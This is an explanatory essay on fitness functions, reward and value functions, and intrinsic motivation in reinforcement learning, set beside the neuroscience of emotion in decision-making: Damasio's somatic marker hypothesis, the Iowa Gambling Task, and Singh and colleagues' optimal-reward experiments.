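# Fitness Functions and Intrinsic Motivation in AI: Could Machines Learn What Matters?

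## What are fitness functions, rewards and intrinsic motivation?

Every learning system needs a way to tell better from worse. A computer program usually uses a number, such as a score for a finished solution or a running count of points that the program tries to raise. People and other animals have likes and dislikes. They get hungry, bored, curious and afraid, and these states affect what they attend to and learn. Psychologists and computer scientists study how such evaluations arise and steer behaviour, and many have asked whether a machine that has only a number could ever work out for itself what is worth doing.

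Some writers think not. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Emotions evaluate from within: they tell a person what is good or bad for that person, and nobody else has to supply the verdict.
2. This evaluation directs human learning.
3. Computers have no such evaluation, only the criterion their designers give them.
4. A criterion fixed by a designer cannot replace it in open-ended work, where nobody can say beforehand what a good result will look like.
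5. So machines that are to do open-ended work need a value system of their own.

The theoretical physicist Claudius Gros comes close to defending all of it. His paper *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences* (2021) starts from the problem of choosing what to do next among many options. He argues that calculation cannot settle this because much of the world is chaotic, and the computing time needed to forecast it grows exponentially as one looks further ahead. Reasoning can identify the options, but something has to weigh them, and in people emotions do this. Gros concludes that an AI at or above the human level would also need a wide range of emotional states. He means functional emotions, which are states that serve the function of an emotion whether or not anything is felt.

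Other writers agree that computers have only borrowed criteria but draw a different conclusion. Edge's short essay *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* traces human values and emotions to evolution and holds that an AI will have whatever values its makers choose. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that AI systems have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values, and that they can set sub-goals under a goal that a user supplies but have no basis for choosing a goal of their own. Both works present this as reassuring, since a machine without drives has no motive to seize power, and neither argues that machines ought to have their own values. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio do favour giving machines something like values of their own. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*,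 which describes their work, a robot that had to protect its own existence would discover its basic goals and values for itself.

The disagreement is mostly about whether a designer's criterion can guide open-ended work. If it can, a machine might have no emotions at all and lose nothing by it. But "criterion" can mean several different things, and the differences become clear when we look at how a search or learning program runs.

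### Scoring a whole solution

A fitness function is a rule that scores a whole solution, or a whole lifetime of behaviour, and a search process uses those scores to choose what to keep. For example, suppose a toy robot on a straight track follows a plan of four moves, each forward (F) or back (B). The fitness function counts how many squares ahead of the start the robot finishes. A program writes four random plans. FBBF and FFBB return the robot to the start and score 0, BBFB scores −2, and FBFF scores 2. The program keeps FBFF, deletes the others, and makes three copies with one random change in each: BBFF (0), FBFB (0) and FFFF (4). No four-move plan can score more than 4, so the search has found the best plan in two rounds.

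This process never identifies the second move in FBFF as the mistake. It scores the whole plan, and a lucky change happens to fix it. The robot learns nothing while it moves. Natural selection works in much the same way, with reproductive success as the score, except that nobody wrote the rule down. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) extends the idea to machines that do learn during their lives. Its fitness function converts the full history of an agent's interactions with its environment into one number.

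### Reward, policy and value

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each moment, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and acts, and a component called a critic returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that links states to actions. Andrew Barto (2012) explains in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that the agent adjusts its policy to increase the total reward it can expect from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

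The mathematics doesn't specify where the number comes from, and almost any rule that turns states into numbers makes a well-posed problem. In practice people write the rule, and Kory Mathewson's *The Reward Problem* (2024) describes some famous cases. The program that mastered the board game Go received 0 for every move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Even this required choosing a rule set, because in rare cases different Go rule sets produce different winners. For the team video game Dota, OpenAI's researchers added up many signals from the game, using weights picked by Dota experts. When they tried rewarding only wins and losses, training ran about ten times more slowly and partly stalled. It is accurate to say that systems like these have "only the criterion their designers give them."

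A reward that comes only at the end leaves the agent with a puzzle: which of its many moves earned it? The usual remedy is a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state. Samuel Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives the standard definition, which for an agent with only one route open to it shrinks to

V(s) = R(s) + γ · V(s′)

Here R(s) is the reward in the present state, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards more the further off they are. For example, an agent starts on square 1 of a three-square corridor and walks to square 3, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The other squares give no reward, and the discount is 0.9. Square 3 is worth 1, square 2 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and square 1 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

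The agent starts without these numbers. Suppose it begins with an estimate of 0 for every square and, on each square, replaces its estimate for that square with the reward there plus 0.9 times its current estimate for the next square.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After run 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

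Value spreads backwards by one square per run. The reward prediction error is the gap between the old estimate and the new one. At square 2 it is 0.9 on the second run, and from the fourth run onwards it is zero everywhere. Practical programs move each estimate only part of the way towards its new value, so they need more runs. If the designer set the discount to 0.5, the same three squares would be worth 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and distant rewards would count for much less.

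Once an agent has good values, it hardly needs to plan. Aapo Hyvärinen's chapter *Frustration due to reward prediction error* gives the example of a delivery robot that has learned how far every building is from the town hall. To get there, it moves to whichever nearby building is closest to the town hall, and then repeats this.

The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has compared emotions to a value function. A chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong before the game ends. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he suggested to Dwarkesh Patel that emotions adjust the human value function in some way that evolution has hardcoded. The comparison is loose, because the values in the corridor are learned, and a hardcoded signal is more like a reward. Sutskever also said there was no great machine-learning analogy, and he allowed that training on enormous amounts of human text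 might supply the same thing.

### Hull's drives

Psychologists make a related distinction between primary and secondary rewards in animals. Primary rewards, such as food, drink and escape from pain, are rewarding from the start. Secondary rewards become rewarding when they come to predict primary ones. Square 2 gives no reward, but once the agent has learned what follows it, the agent's predicted reward rises when it reaches that square. In many learning programs, such a rise itself acts as a reward.

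In the 1940s the American psychologist Clark Hull tried to build a theory of all motivation from these two pieces. In his theory, a bodily deficit, such as a lack of food or water, creates a drive. Reducing the drive is the primary reward, and it reinforces the behaviour that led to it. An animal wants other things only because they have come to predict the reduction of a drive. The theory drew on the idea of homeostasis, that a body keeps quantities such as energy and temperature within a range that allows survival.

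*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a modern mathematical version of the theory, in which reward is the reduction in drive that an outcome causes. Suppose the ideal energy level is 10 and drive is the distance from it. An animal at 6 that eats three units of food goes from a drive of 4 to a drive of 1, so its reward is 3. An animal at 10 that eats the same meal goes from a drive of 0 to a drive of 3, so its reward is −3. Engineers have built robots that use this kind of reward, with battery charge or temperature in place of blood sugar.

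Animals kept doing things that Hull's theory couldn't explain. If it had been right, internal evaluation would require only a set of gauges and whatever the animal had learned to associate with them, which a machine could have today.

### Monkeys with puzzles, rats that would not eat

In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on complicated mechanical puzzles without food or water as a reward. His paper seems to have introduced the term "intrinsic motivation". Singh and colleagues list further cases: under certain conditions, hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating; rats endured the pain of crossing electrified grids to reach new places; and monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Baldassarre's *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) also describes a 1955 experiment in which a light suddenly turning on could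 train an animal much as food does, even though the light was of no use to it.

None of this means that curiosity generally beats hunger. It does mean that something other than bodily need can move an animal, sometimes strongly.

A follower of Hull could answer that exploring had led to food in the past and so had become a secondary reward. But secondary rewards fade unless they keep occurring with the primary reward they predict, whereas the chance to explore stays rewarding without this pairing. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they have had time to learn that exploring leads to other rewards. Daniel Berlyne, who did much of the work on curiosity, increasingly doubted that exploration derived from hunger, thirst, sex, pain or fear. Most psychologists came to agree that its appeal is inborn.

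Harlow's proposal of a "manipulation drive" roughly amounted to adding curiosity to Hull's list of drives. Barto recounts that Robert White objected in 1959 that this would hardly be a drive. It doesn't come from a bodily deficit, and nothing satisfies it the way a meal satisfies hunger. A more serious problem is that reducing a drive is supposed to reward the animal, but reduced curiosity looks a lot like boredom, which isn't the goal of exploring. White proposed a general urge to deal effectively with one's surroundings, which operates when no bodily need is urgent. He thought Hull's account was incomplete but not entirely wrong.

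A 1957 rat experiment suggests what this urge responds to. William Dember and two colleagues put rats in a figure-eight runway whose loops had different striped walls, so that a rat running through one loop saw a more complex, changing pattern. Rats that first preferred the simpler loop later spent most of their time in the complex one, but rats that first preferred the complex loop rarely switched. Dember proposed that animals like things slightly more complex than they are used to, and that things become simpler to them with experience. Berlyne likewise held that moderate novelty is the most pleasing. On either account, what an animal finds interesting depends on what it has already learned, so a fixed list of attractive objects could not capture it.

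### Inside and outside

The review *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a definition from psychology, in which intrinsic motivation means doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". Extrinsic motivation aims at a separate result, such as praise or money. Programmers have borrowed both terms. According to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a common approach is to compute an intrinsic reward, such as one for exploring, and combine it with the task reward in a weighted sum.

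Whether motivation is extrinsic or intrinsic depends on whether the animal is after a separate result, not on whether the reward comes from outside or inside the body. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) classes hunger as internal but extrinsic, because a hungry animal looks for food to relieve its hunger. The textbook case of intrinsic motivation is Harlow's monkeys working on puzzles, which were objects outside their bodies. Even with food, the reward depends partly on the animal's internal state. In an experiment that Barto describes, rats learned while hungry to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter tested them well fed, they ran more slowly straight away, before they could find that the food had become less rewarding.

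Another, more basic reason is that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal. A food pellet is outside the rat, but neurons in the rat's brain produce the signal that makes it come back for more. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning obscures this by showing reward reaching the agent from "the environment". Barto points out that the agent in the diagram corresponds only to the part of the animal that learns from reward. The critic, which generates the reward signal, belongs to the same nervous system. He and Singh's group doubt that any sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward, and propose a scale of how directly an activity bears on reproductive success, with eating towards one end and play towards the other.

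This complicates the phrase "from within" in the argument about machines. A robot that carries its own reward code qualifies if the phrase means that the signal arises inside the system. If it means that the individual set the criterion, animals fail as well, since rats don't choose to like sugar. For Heylighen, the difference lies in the purpose of the evaluation. An organism must maintain itself or die, and its inner evaluators act as a proxy for that test. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill. A computer that loses power stops and does nothing to restore it.

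In Gershman's more formal version, a criterion is exogenous if its definition doesn't refer to the agent, so that it could be used to score any agent in the same way, and endogenous if it depends on the agent's own features. Most reinforcement learning uses exogenous criteria. But he points out that one can redraw the boundary between agent and environment so that an inner state such as hunger counts as part of the environment. Any agent that picks its own goals in his scheme can then be described formally as an ordinary agent with a fixed reward function and a larger set of states.

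## Do emotions direct human decisions and learning?

The argument about machines starts from the claim that emotions tell people what is good or bad for them, and that this directs what they learn. Much of the evidence comes from people with brain damage. The most famous is a patient Antonio Damasio called Elliot, a successful professional in his thirties who lost parts of both frontal lobes to a meningioma, a tumour that grows from the membranes around the brain. Psychiatric Times' *Antonio Damasio's Descartes' Error* describes Elliot as cool, unemotional and unemployable after surgery. Yet he scored well above average on an IQ test, and the Los Angeles Times (1994) described him as coherent and smart, with a flawless memory of his own life.

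Medical papers describe a patient called E.V.R. whose history fits Elliot's so closely that he is almost certainly the same man. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) reports that E.V.R. was a 35-year-old accountant who went back to work three months after his operation. He then quit to join a building partnership with a former co-worker who had lost his job, and lost all his savings. Later employers fired him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and a second marriage also ended in divorce.

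*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that the patient got a perfect score on a laboratory card-sorting test in which the sorting rule keeps changing. He also did as well as other people at solving social problems and ethical dilemmas that researchers described to him. Yet he often didn't do what he could work out a sensible person would do.

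*The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes the same pattern in other patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. They speak, reason and remember normally, but they struggle to plan a working day or choose suitable friends and partners, and they lose money and social standing through their choices. They also show little emotion in situations that would normally provoke it. Since nothing else in the test results could explain the bad decisions, Damasio suspected that the loss of emotion was the cause.

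### Somatic markers

His explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. A somatic marker is a bodily reaction, or the brain's imitation of one, that marks a possible action as good or bad ("somatic" means "of the body"). Suppose a man once lent money to an unreliable friend, lost it and felt sick about it. Years later, another unreliable friend offers him a business partnership. According to Damasio, the following happens.

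1. After the first loss, the man's ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and the bodily state that went with it. It stores only the link, while other parts of the brain hold the facts.
2. When the new offer arrives, he recalls relevant facts and imagines what might follow. At about the same time, the stored link sets off the old bodily state, partly through the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps to produce emotional responses.
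3. His body may really change, for example with a tight stomach. Alternatively, the brain areas that monitor the body may behave as if it had changed. Damasio thinks this "as if" route may be the more common one.
4. The bodily state coincides with the thought of signing the contract and marks that option as bad. The man may notice a gut feeling, or the marker may bias him without his noticing.
5. He drops the option and reasons about the ones that are left.

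So markers reduce the amount of reasoning a decision needs, but they don't replace it. Damasio argues that without them all the options look about equally good, and a person has to compare a long list of possible outcomes by logic alone. This is slow and makes poor use of past experience. He adds that some bodily states strengthen attention and working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

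His group tested the bodily part of the idea by measuring skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly. They showed people neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies. Healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes reacted to the disturbing pictures. The ventromedial patients didn't, although they reacted normally to a sudden loud noise, which showed that their bodies could still produce the response.

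### The Iowa Gambling Task

Bechara and colleagues then built a card game to reproduce the patients' everyday problem in the laboratory. The player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards. The goal is to make as much profit as possible by drawing one card at a time from any deck. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know this in advance.

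| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win on every card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Penalties in the first ten cards | Five, from $150 to $350 | One of $1,250 | Five of $50 | One of $250 |
| Net result of those ten cards | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay more on each card but lose money overall. Players can't calculate their exact net gains or losses from each deck as they play. Even people with superior memory and IQ couldn't give the net figures when the researchers asked them to keep track aloud. As in much of life, players have to form a rough sense of which choices are turning out well.

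The researchers compared 44 healthy people with E.V.R. and six patients with similar damage. The healthy players tried all four decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved mostly to C and D. The patients also began by sampling, but they kept going back to A and B, lost the whole loan, and had to borrow more. Nine people with damage in other parts of the brain played like the healthy group, so brain damage in general was not the explanation. Healthy players improved when they played the game again, but E.V.R. did not, even though he repeated it after a month, a day after that, and six months later.

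Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, both good and bad. To test whether the patients instead craved big wins or didn't mind losing, they reversed the game so that the penalties came immediately and the larger rewards came later. The immediate penalties influenced the patients more than the later rewards. In the original game, too, the patients avoided a deck for a while after a heavy loss, as healthy players did, but they returned to it sooner.

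For *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), the group recorded skin conductance during the game in seven patients with prefrontal damage and 12 healthy people. After some experience of the decks, the healthy players began to sweat slightly in the seconds before they drew from a bad deck, and this reaction grew as the game went on. The patients never developed it, although they reacted normally after losing money. The healthy players' anticipatory reaction looked like a somatic marker that the patients lacked.

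In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the group stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew and felt about it. They reported that healthy players started to sweat before bad choices, and to prefer the good decks, while they still had no idea which decks were good. On average, these players had a hunch at around the 50th card and a clear understanding at around the 80th. If this was right, bodily reactions guided their choices before they knew anything they could put into words.

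### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions had been too vague. People who are asked to tell everything they know about a game may leave out whatever they aren't sure of. So Maia and McClelland asked 20 students more specific questions at the same points in the game. They rated each deck, estimated its average payoff, and named the deck they would pick if they had to stay with one. Another 20 students got the original questions.

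When asked the specific questions, most students could identify a good deck from the first round, after only 20 cards. A "good" deck here was one of the two that had paid that student best so far. Their answers showed this knowledge at least as early as their choices did, and more reliably. Only two students ever chose well when they couldn't give figures to support the choice. One seemed to be playing at random, and the other gave a sensible reason in words. Maia and McClelland also point out that the 1997 evidence that people chose well before having any hunch was not statistically significant.

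This means the game gives no reason to assume that an unconscious bodily signal guided the choices, though, as they acknowledge, it doesn't prove that conscious knowledge did. The players' knowledge could have caused the sweating, just as someone who knows a dog bites feels nervous near it.

The sweating might not indicate that a deck is bad. Decks A and B lose money, but their results also vary more. Tomb and colleagues altered the game so that the good decks varied more, and players then sweated more before drawing from the good decks, though they still preferred them. Damasio's group replied that the sweating could have been a positive marker. But if the same reaction can mean either "good" or "bad", the brain needs some further bodily signal to tell them apart, and at that time nobody had found one.

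In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that how much players consciously know was never the central issue. Several patients with ventromedial damage worked out which decks were bad and drew from them anyway, apparently because they lacked an emotional signal linking knowledge to action. The patients who knew also didn't sweat, which is hard to explain if knowledge causes the sweating.

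That question has another possible answer. The damage could have cut the connections from knowledge to both sweating and action, in which case the sweating need not guide anything. On timing, Maia and McClelland (2005) went back to their data and found that by the 50th card at least 80% of their students knew that the $50 decks were the good ones. They say there is no statistically significant evidence of greater sweating before choices from the $100 decks earlier than that.

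### Cards in a different order

The order of the cards suggests a different explanation of the patients' behaviour. Deck B pays $100 on each of its first eight cards, then imposes a $1,250 penalty on the ninth. Anyone who samples it early will reasonably conclude that it is a very good deck, and will later have to unlearn this. Psychologists call this reversal learning, in which a person learns that one choice pays and then has to switch when it stops paying.

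Patients with damage low in the frontal lobes have trouble changing a learned response when the rule changes. In an experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, people learned to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone, and then the rule switched. The patients could report that the rule had changed, but they kept responding in the old way. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah later rearranged the cards in the gambling task so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and patients with ventromedial damage played as well overall as healthy people.

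This is hard to explain if the patients lack the markers needed to judge risky options, since the rearranged game was just as uncertain. Bechara and colleagues answered that switching away from a choice requires an emotional marker that acts as a "stop" signal. They added that many such patients pass the card-sorting test, which also requires switching. But Maia and McClelland note that card sorting involves switching between features, such as from colour to shape, which depends on a different part of the frontal lobe. They also describe direct connections from the ventromedial cortex to the striatum, a deeper region involved in selecting actions. Damage to the connected parts of the striatum impairs reversal learning too, so the signal may not need to involve the body.

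Some evidence also doesn't fit neatly with either side. Bechara and colleagues cite Julie Stout's mathematical analysis of patients' choices, which found that the latest result influenced the patients more than the whole run of results did. They seem to have been forgetting an early lesson more than getting stuck on it.

The damage may have affected more than emotion. The 1994 paper raised the possibility that the patients might imagine future outcomes but fail to hold them in mind long enough to reason about them. Later studies found that people with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, which supports working memory, also do badly at the game. Bechara and colleagues accept this but argue that those patients fail for other reasons. Still, a bad score alone can't identify an emotional problem.

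Researchers still dispute the somatic marker hypothesis, the idea that bodily reactions shape decisions. The Psychologist reported that three studies by Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow, in which people decided how far to pump up a balloon, gave it little support. In *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025) call the hypothesis controversial, partly because unsuitable statistics have produced inconsistent results. The 2025 review *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* presents a fairly modest version, in which emotion comes first and contributes to explicit knowledge, but cognition still has a role. The patients do have difficulties and do lack a reaction before bad choices, but no one has proven that the missing reaction causes the difficulties.

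### Training, valuing and prioritising

"Emotions direct learning" can mean at least three things. An emotion might be a training signal that changes what a person will do next time. It might be a quick estimate of how good an option is. Or it might set priorities by affecting what gets attention. Emotions could play one of these roles without the others, and the evidence is much stronger for some roles than for others.

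The strongest evidence is for a training signal, and it comes mostly from research on dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague linked recordings from monkeys to the mathematics of reinforcement learning. When a monkey got an unexpected drop of juice, its dopamine cells fired in a burst. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired at the light instead of the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, the cells fired less than normal at the moment it was due.

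This is what a reward prediction error would look like. If the juice has a value of 1 and we ignore discounting, the monkey at first expects 0 and gets 1, so the error is +1. After training, the light raises the monkey's expectation from 0 to 1, which is also an error of +1. The juice then arrives as expected, so the error is 0. If the juice doesn't come, the monkey expects 1 and gets 0, so the error is −1. The burst moves from the juice to the light much as value spread backwards along the three-square corridor.

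So brains learn from an internal signal of better and worse. But a burst of dopamine lasts a fraction of a second and isn't a feeling. It is also the part of human evaluation that most resembles what a reinforcement-learning program already has, so it is weak evidence that machines lack something.

Mood is closer to what people usually mean by emotion. In 2014, Robb Rutledge and colleagues had people gamble for small sums and repeatedly report how happy they were. Their happiness depended less on how much they had won than on whether they had recently been doing better than they expected. Eran Eldar, Yael Niv and colleagues have since proposed that mood is a running summary of recent prediction errors, and that it affects how good the next outcome seems. This could be useful to an animal. If the first three trees it visits in spring have more fruit than it expected, the other trees probably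 do too, and a good mood would raise its expectations of them before it visits them. On this account, mood adjusts the training signal, and a program could keep the same kind of running average.

Two rare cases suggest what happens when the emotional signal is missing from early life. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues studied two adults whose prefrontal damage dated from before they were 16 months old. They behaved badly towards other people, as patients injured in adulthood often do, but unlike those patients they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. E.V.R. could still give sensible answers about how to behave, presumably because he had learned them before his tumour. These two may never have learned them. We would expect this if emotion helps to teach social rules, though two patients are thin evidence.

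Other kinds of learning seem to depend much less on emotion. Damasio's adult patients went on learning facts and skills normally, despite their muted emotions. This is a challenge to the view that emotion directs all human learning.

Somatic markers mainly serve the second role, quickly estimating value, so the evidence for that role is the disputed evidence from the card game. The third role, influencing priorities, has the least direct support. If bodily states boost attention, as Damasio suggests, emotion would have some influence on priorities, and Gros makes this its main function in his model. E.V.R.'s disorganised working days fit this idea, but they would also fit poor estimates of value, because someone who can't tell which task matters more will have trouble deciding where to start.

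### Sutskever's patient

Ilya Sutskever was drawing on a case much like Elliot's when he told Patel that emotions must be "some kind of a value function thing". He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man stayed articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever wondered what this implied about the role of built-in emotions in making someone a viable agent.

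He was speaking from memory and named no patient. If he meant Elliot, the cause was a tumour and the surgery to remove it. The good test results and the financial losses match Elliot's case, and Damasio describes slow decisions in such patients. The claim that the man felt nothing at all is too strong, since the ventromedial patients in Damasio's experiments still reacted to loud noises and to losing money. E.V.R. could make decisions, but many of them turned out badly. He left a job, invested his savings, remarried, and later made plans for a luxury travel business.

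The forum post *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* raises similar doubts. Its author finds it hard to see how anyone could function with no emotion at all, and asks how we know that the damage spared the man's cognition. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* draws almost the opposite lesson, that evolution made people robust enough that a man could lose his emotions and remain fine in many ways. E.V.R.'s test scores did remain fine, but that seems a poor description of his life.

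Sutskever also suggested that emotions are fairly simple, and that this is why they still serve us well in a world very different from the one they evolved in, with exceptions such as hunger where food is plentiful. The forum post calls this view an "anti-emotion prejudice", the old habit of treating emotions as primitive and thoughts as sophisticated. Damasio's theory suggests that both views are partly right. A marker may be little more than "good" or "bad", but what triggers it can be as complicated as a business offer from a particular kind of friend.

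His own caveats matter more for the argument about machines. He allowed that pre-training on human text might supply what the man had lost. He also said that a value function makes learning more efficient, but that anything it does can be done without it, "just more slowly". The fundamental problem, in his view, was that current models generalise much worse than people do. If he is right about value functions, a machine without emotions would be slower, but the lack of emotions would not by itself prevent it from solving any kind of problem.

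E.V.R. does not fit this view well. If he had lost only a shortcut, he should have improved at the card game with practice, but after four sessions he had not. He may have needed many more sessions, or the damage may have removed more than a value function.

The case also gives little support to the idea that evolution hardcoded the missing part. Damasio thinks markers grew out of an ancient mechanism for choosing responses that help an animal survive, but each person learns from experience which situations trigger them. His patients still reacted to a loud noise, which needs no such learning, and to losing money. But they didn't react beforehand, when they were about to make a choice that had cost them money in the past. In reinforcement learning terms, their rewards seem to have been less impaired than their learned predictions of reward.

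## Why would evolution reward anything other than fitness?

Damasio's patients seem to have kept most of their built-in rewards, and in animals those rewards come from natural selection, whose only criterion is reproductive success. Yet animals are born liking sugar, disliking pain and enjoying play, none of which is reproduction. It might seem simpler for an animal to want as many descendants as possible and work out the rest for itself.

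Singh and colleagues tested this idea on simulated animals. Agents rewarded only for fitness ended up less fit than agents also rewarded for other things. The main reason is that a real learner has a short life and limited abilities, so it can't learn enough from fitness alone, and what it does learn comes too late.

### Two searches, one inside the other

Their framework has an inner and an outer search. The inner search is ordinary reinforcement learning over one life, and the reward function stays fixed throughout. The outer search stands in for evolution. It tries many reward functions, lets agents live whole lives with each one, and picks the one whose agents end up with the highest fitness on average. Singh and colleagues call this the optimal reward function, r*:

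r* = arg max over r ∈ R of 𝔼(E ∼ P) 𝔼(h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩) F(h)

- R is the set of reward functions that the search can choose from, and r is one of them.
- A is the agent, including its learning method and settings. A(r) is that agent with reward function r.
- E is an environment, and P says how likely each environment is.
- h is a history, meaning everything the agent observes and does in one life. ⟨A(r), E⟩ is the range of lives that this agent could have in this environment, since chance makes them differ.
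- F is the fitness function, which turns a history into one number.
- 𝔼 means "take the average", here over possible lives and then over environments.
- "arg max" means "the r that makes this average as large as possible".

For example, suppose an animal is equally likely to be born in a green valley or a dry one. If it finds only eating rewarding, it leaves 8 offspring in the green valley and none in the dry one, an average of 4. If it also enjoys digging, it wastes some time digging in the green valley and leaves 6, but it finds roots in the dry one and leaves 4. The average is now 5, so selection favours the animal that enjoys digging.

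One candidate in R is the fitness-based reward, which the agent receives only for events that F counts. The optimal reward can't do worse than this, because the search could have picked the fitness-based one. Experiments are needed to find out whether any other candidate does better.

### Opening boxes that have no food

The first experiment took place on a 6 by 6 grid. Walls with gaps divided the grid into four rooms, and two of its four corners each held a box. The boxes' positions differed between environments but stayed the same throughout an agent's life. The agent could move in four directions, open a box or eat.

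A closed box held food. When the agent opened the box, it stayed half-open for one step, then opened fully and the food escaped. So the agent had to reach a closed box, open it and eat on the next step. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness and left the agent full for one step. An open box had a 10% chance of closing again at each step.

The researchers tried about 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes, regardless of the agent's location. In one condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and there was always food. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so no agent could gain fitness in the first half of its life.

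These were the best reward functions that the search found:

| State | Food throughout | No food in first half |
|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Full, only one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
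| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Eating has the highest reward in both conditions, but opening a box is also rewarded, even though it adds nothing to fitness. In the right-hand column, the reward for opening a box is −0.01, which is still attractive because the reward for every other hungry state is −0.05.

The condition with no early food shows why this helps. The best fitness-based reward gave 0.5 for being full and −0.01 for everything else, so every state scored −0.01 for the first 10,000 steps and the agent had no reason to prefer one place to another. The agent with the better reward function spent that time "playing" with empty boxes, learning where they were, how to get there and how to open them. When food appeared, it began to gain fitness at nearly its full rate, while the other agent still had to discover that boxes mattered.

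The better agent also ran back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other one usually takes fewer. The agent with the fitness-based reward mostly waited near one box.

Food comes from boxes in all of these environments, so that fact can be built into the reward function. The corners that hold the boxes vary, so each agent has to learn where they are and store this in its value function. This difference explains why evolution would supply a liking for play but not knowledge of where the boxes are.

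The experiment shows that a reward for play can arise from selection for eating alone, but not how easily this happens. The researchers decided that reward functions could depend on the state of the boxes, and they set the 10% chance of closing so that running between boxes would help the agents eat more. Agents with some other reward functions kept the boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

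### Just enough thirst

An earlier experiment shows how finely a reward may need tuning. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) put food in one corner of the same kind of grid and water in another. The agent gained 1 point of fitness for each step it wasn't hungry, and eating kept hunger away for one step. Drinking added no fitness itself, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after drinking it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

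The experiment tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but most thirst penalties didn't help. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and agents with much larger penalties drank so often that they didn't eat enough.

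With a fitness-based reward, an agent can learn only indirectly that water matters. It has to drink, walk back to the food, eat, and then propagate the value of that meal back to the earlier steps, including the drink. With a penalty for thirst, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately.

### Limited learners

Singh and colleagues accept that the agents could have managed with fitness alone, given enough time, a good learning method and an unchanging world. They also cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants. Other rewards are useful because no animal has that understanding.

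Sorg (2011) tested this in *The Optimal Reward Problem* by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. The agent looked for worms in a small maze, and a new worm appeared elsewhere whenever it ate one. Reaching a worm could require planning up to eight steps ahead. Agents that planned fewer than eight steps ahead could do better with an extra reward for actions they hadn't tried recently, which kept them searching. Agents that planned eight or more steps ahead gained nothing from the extra reward.

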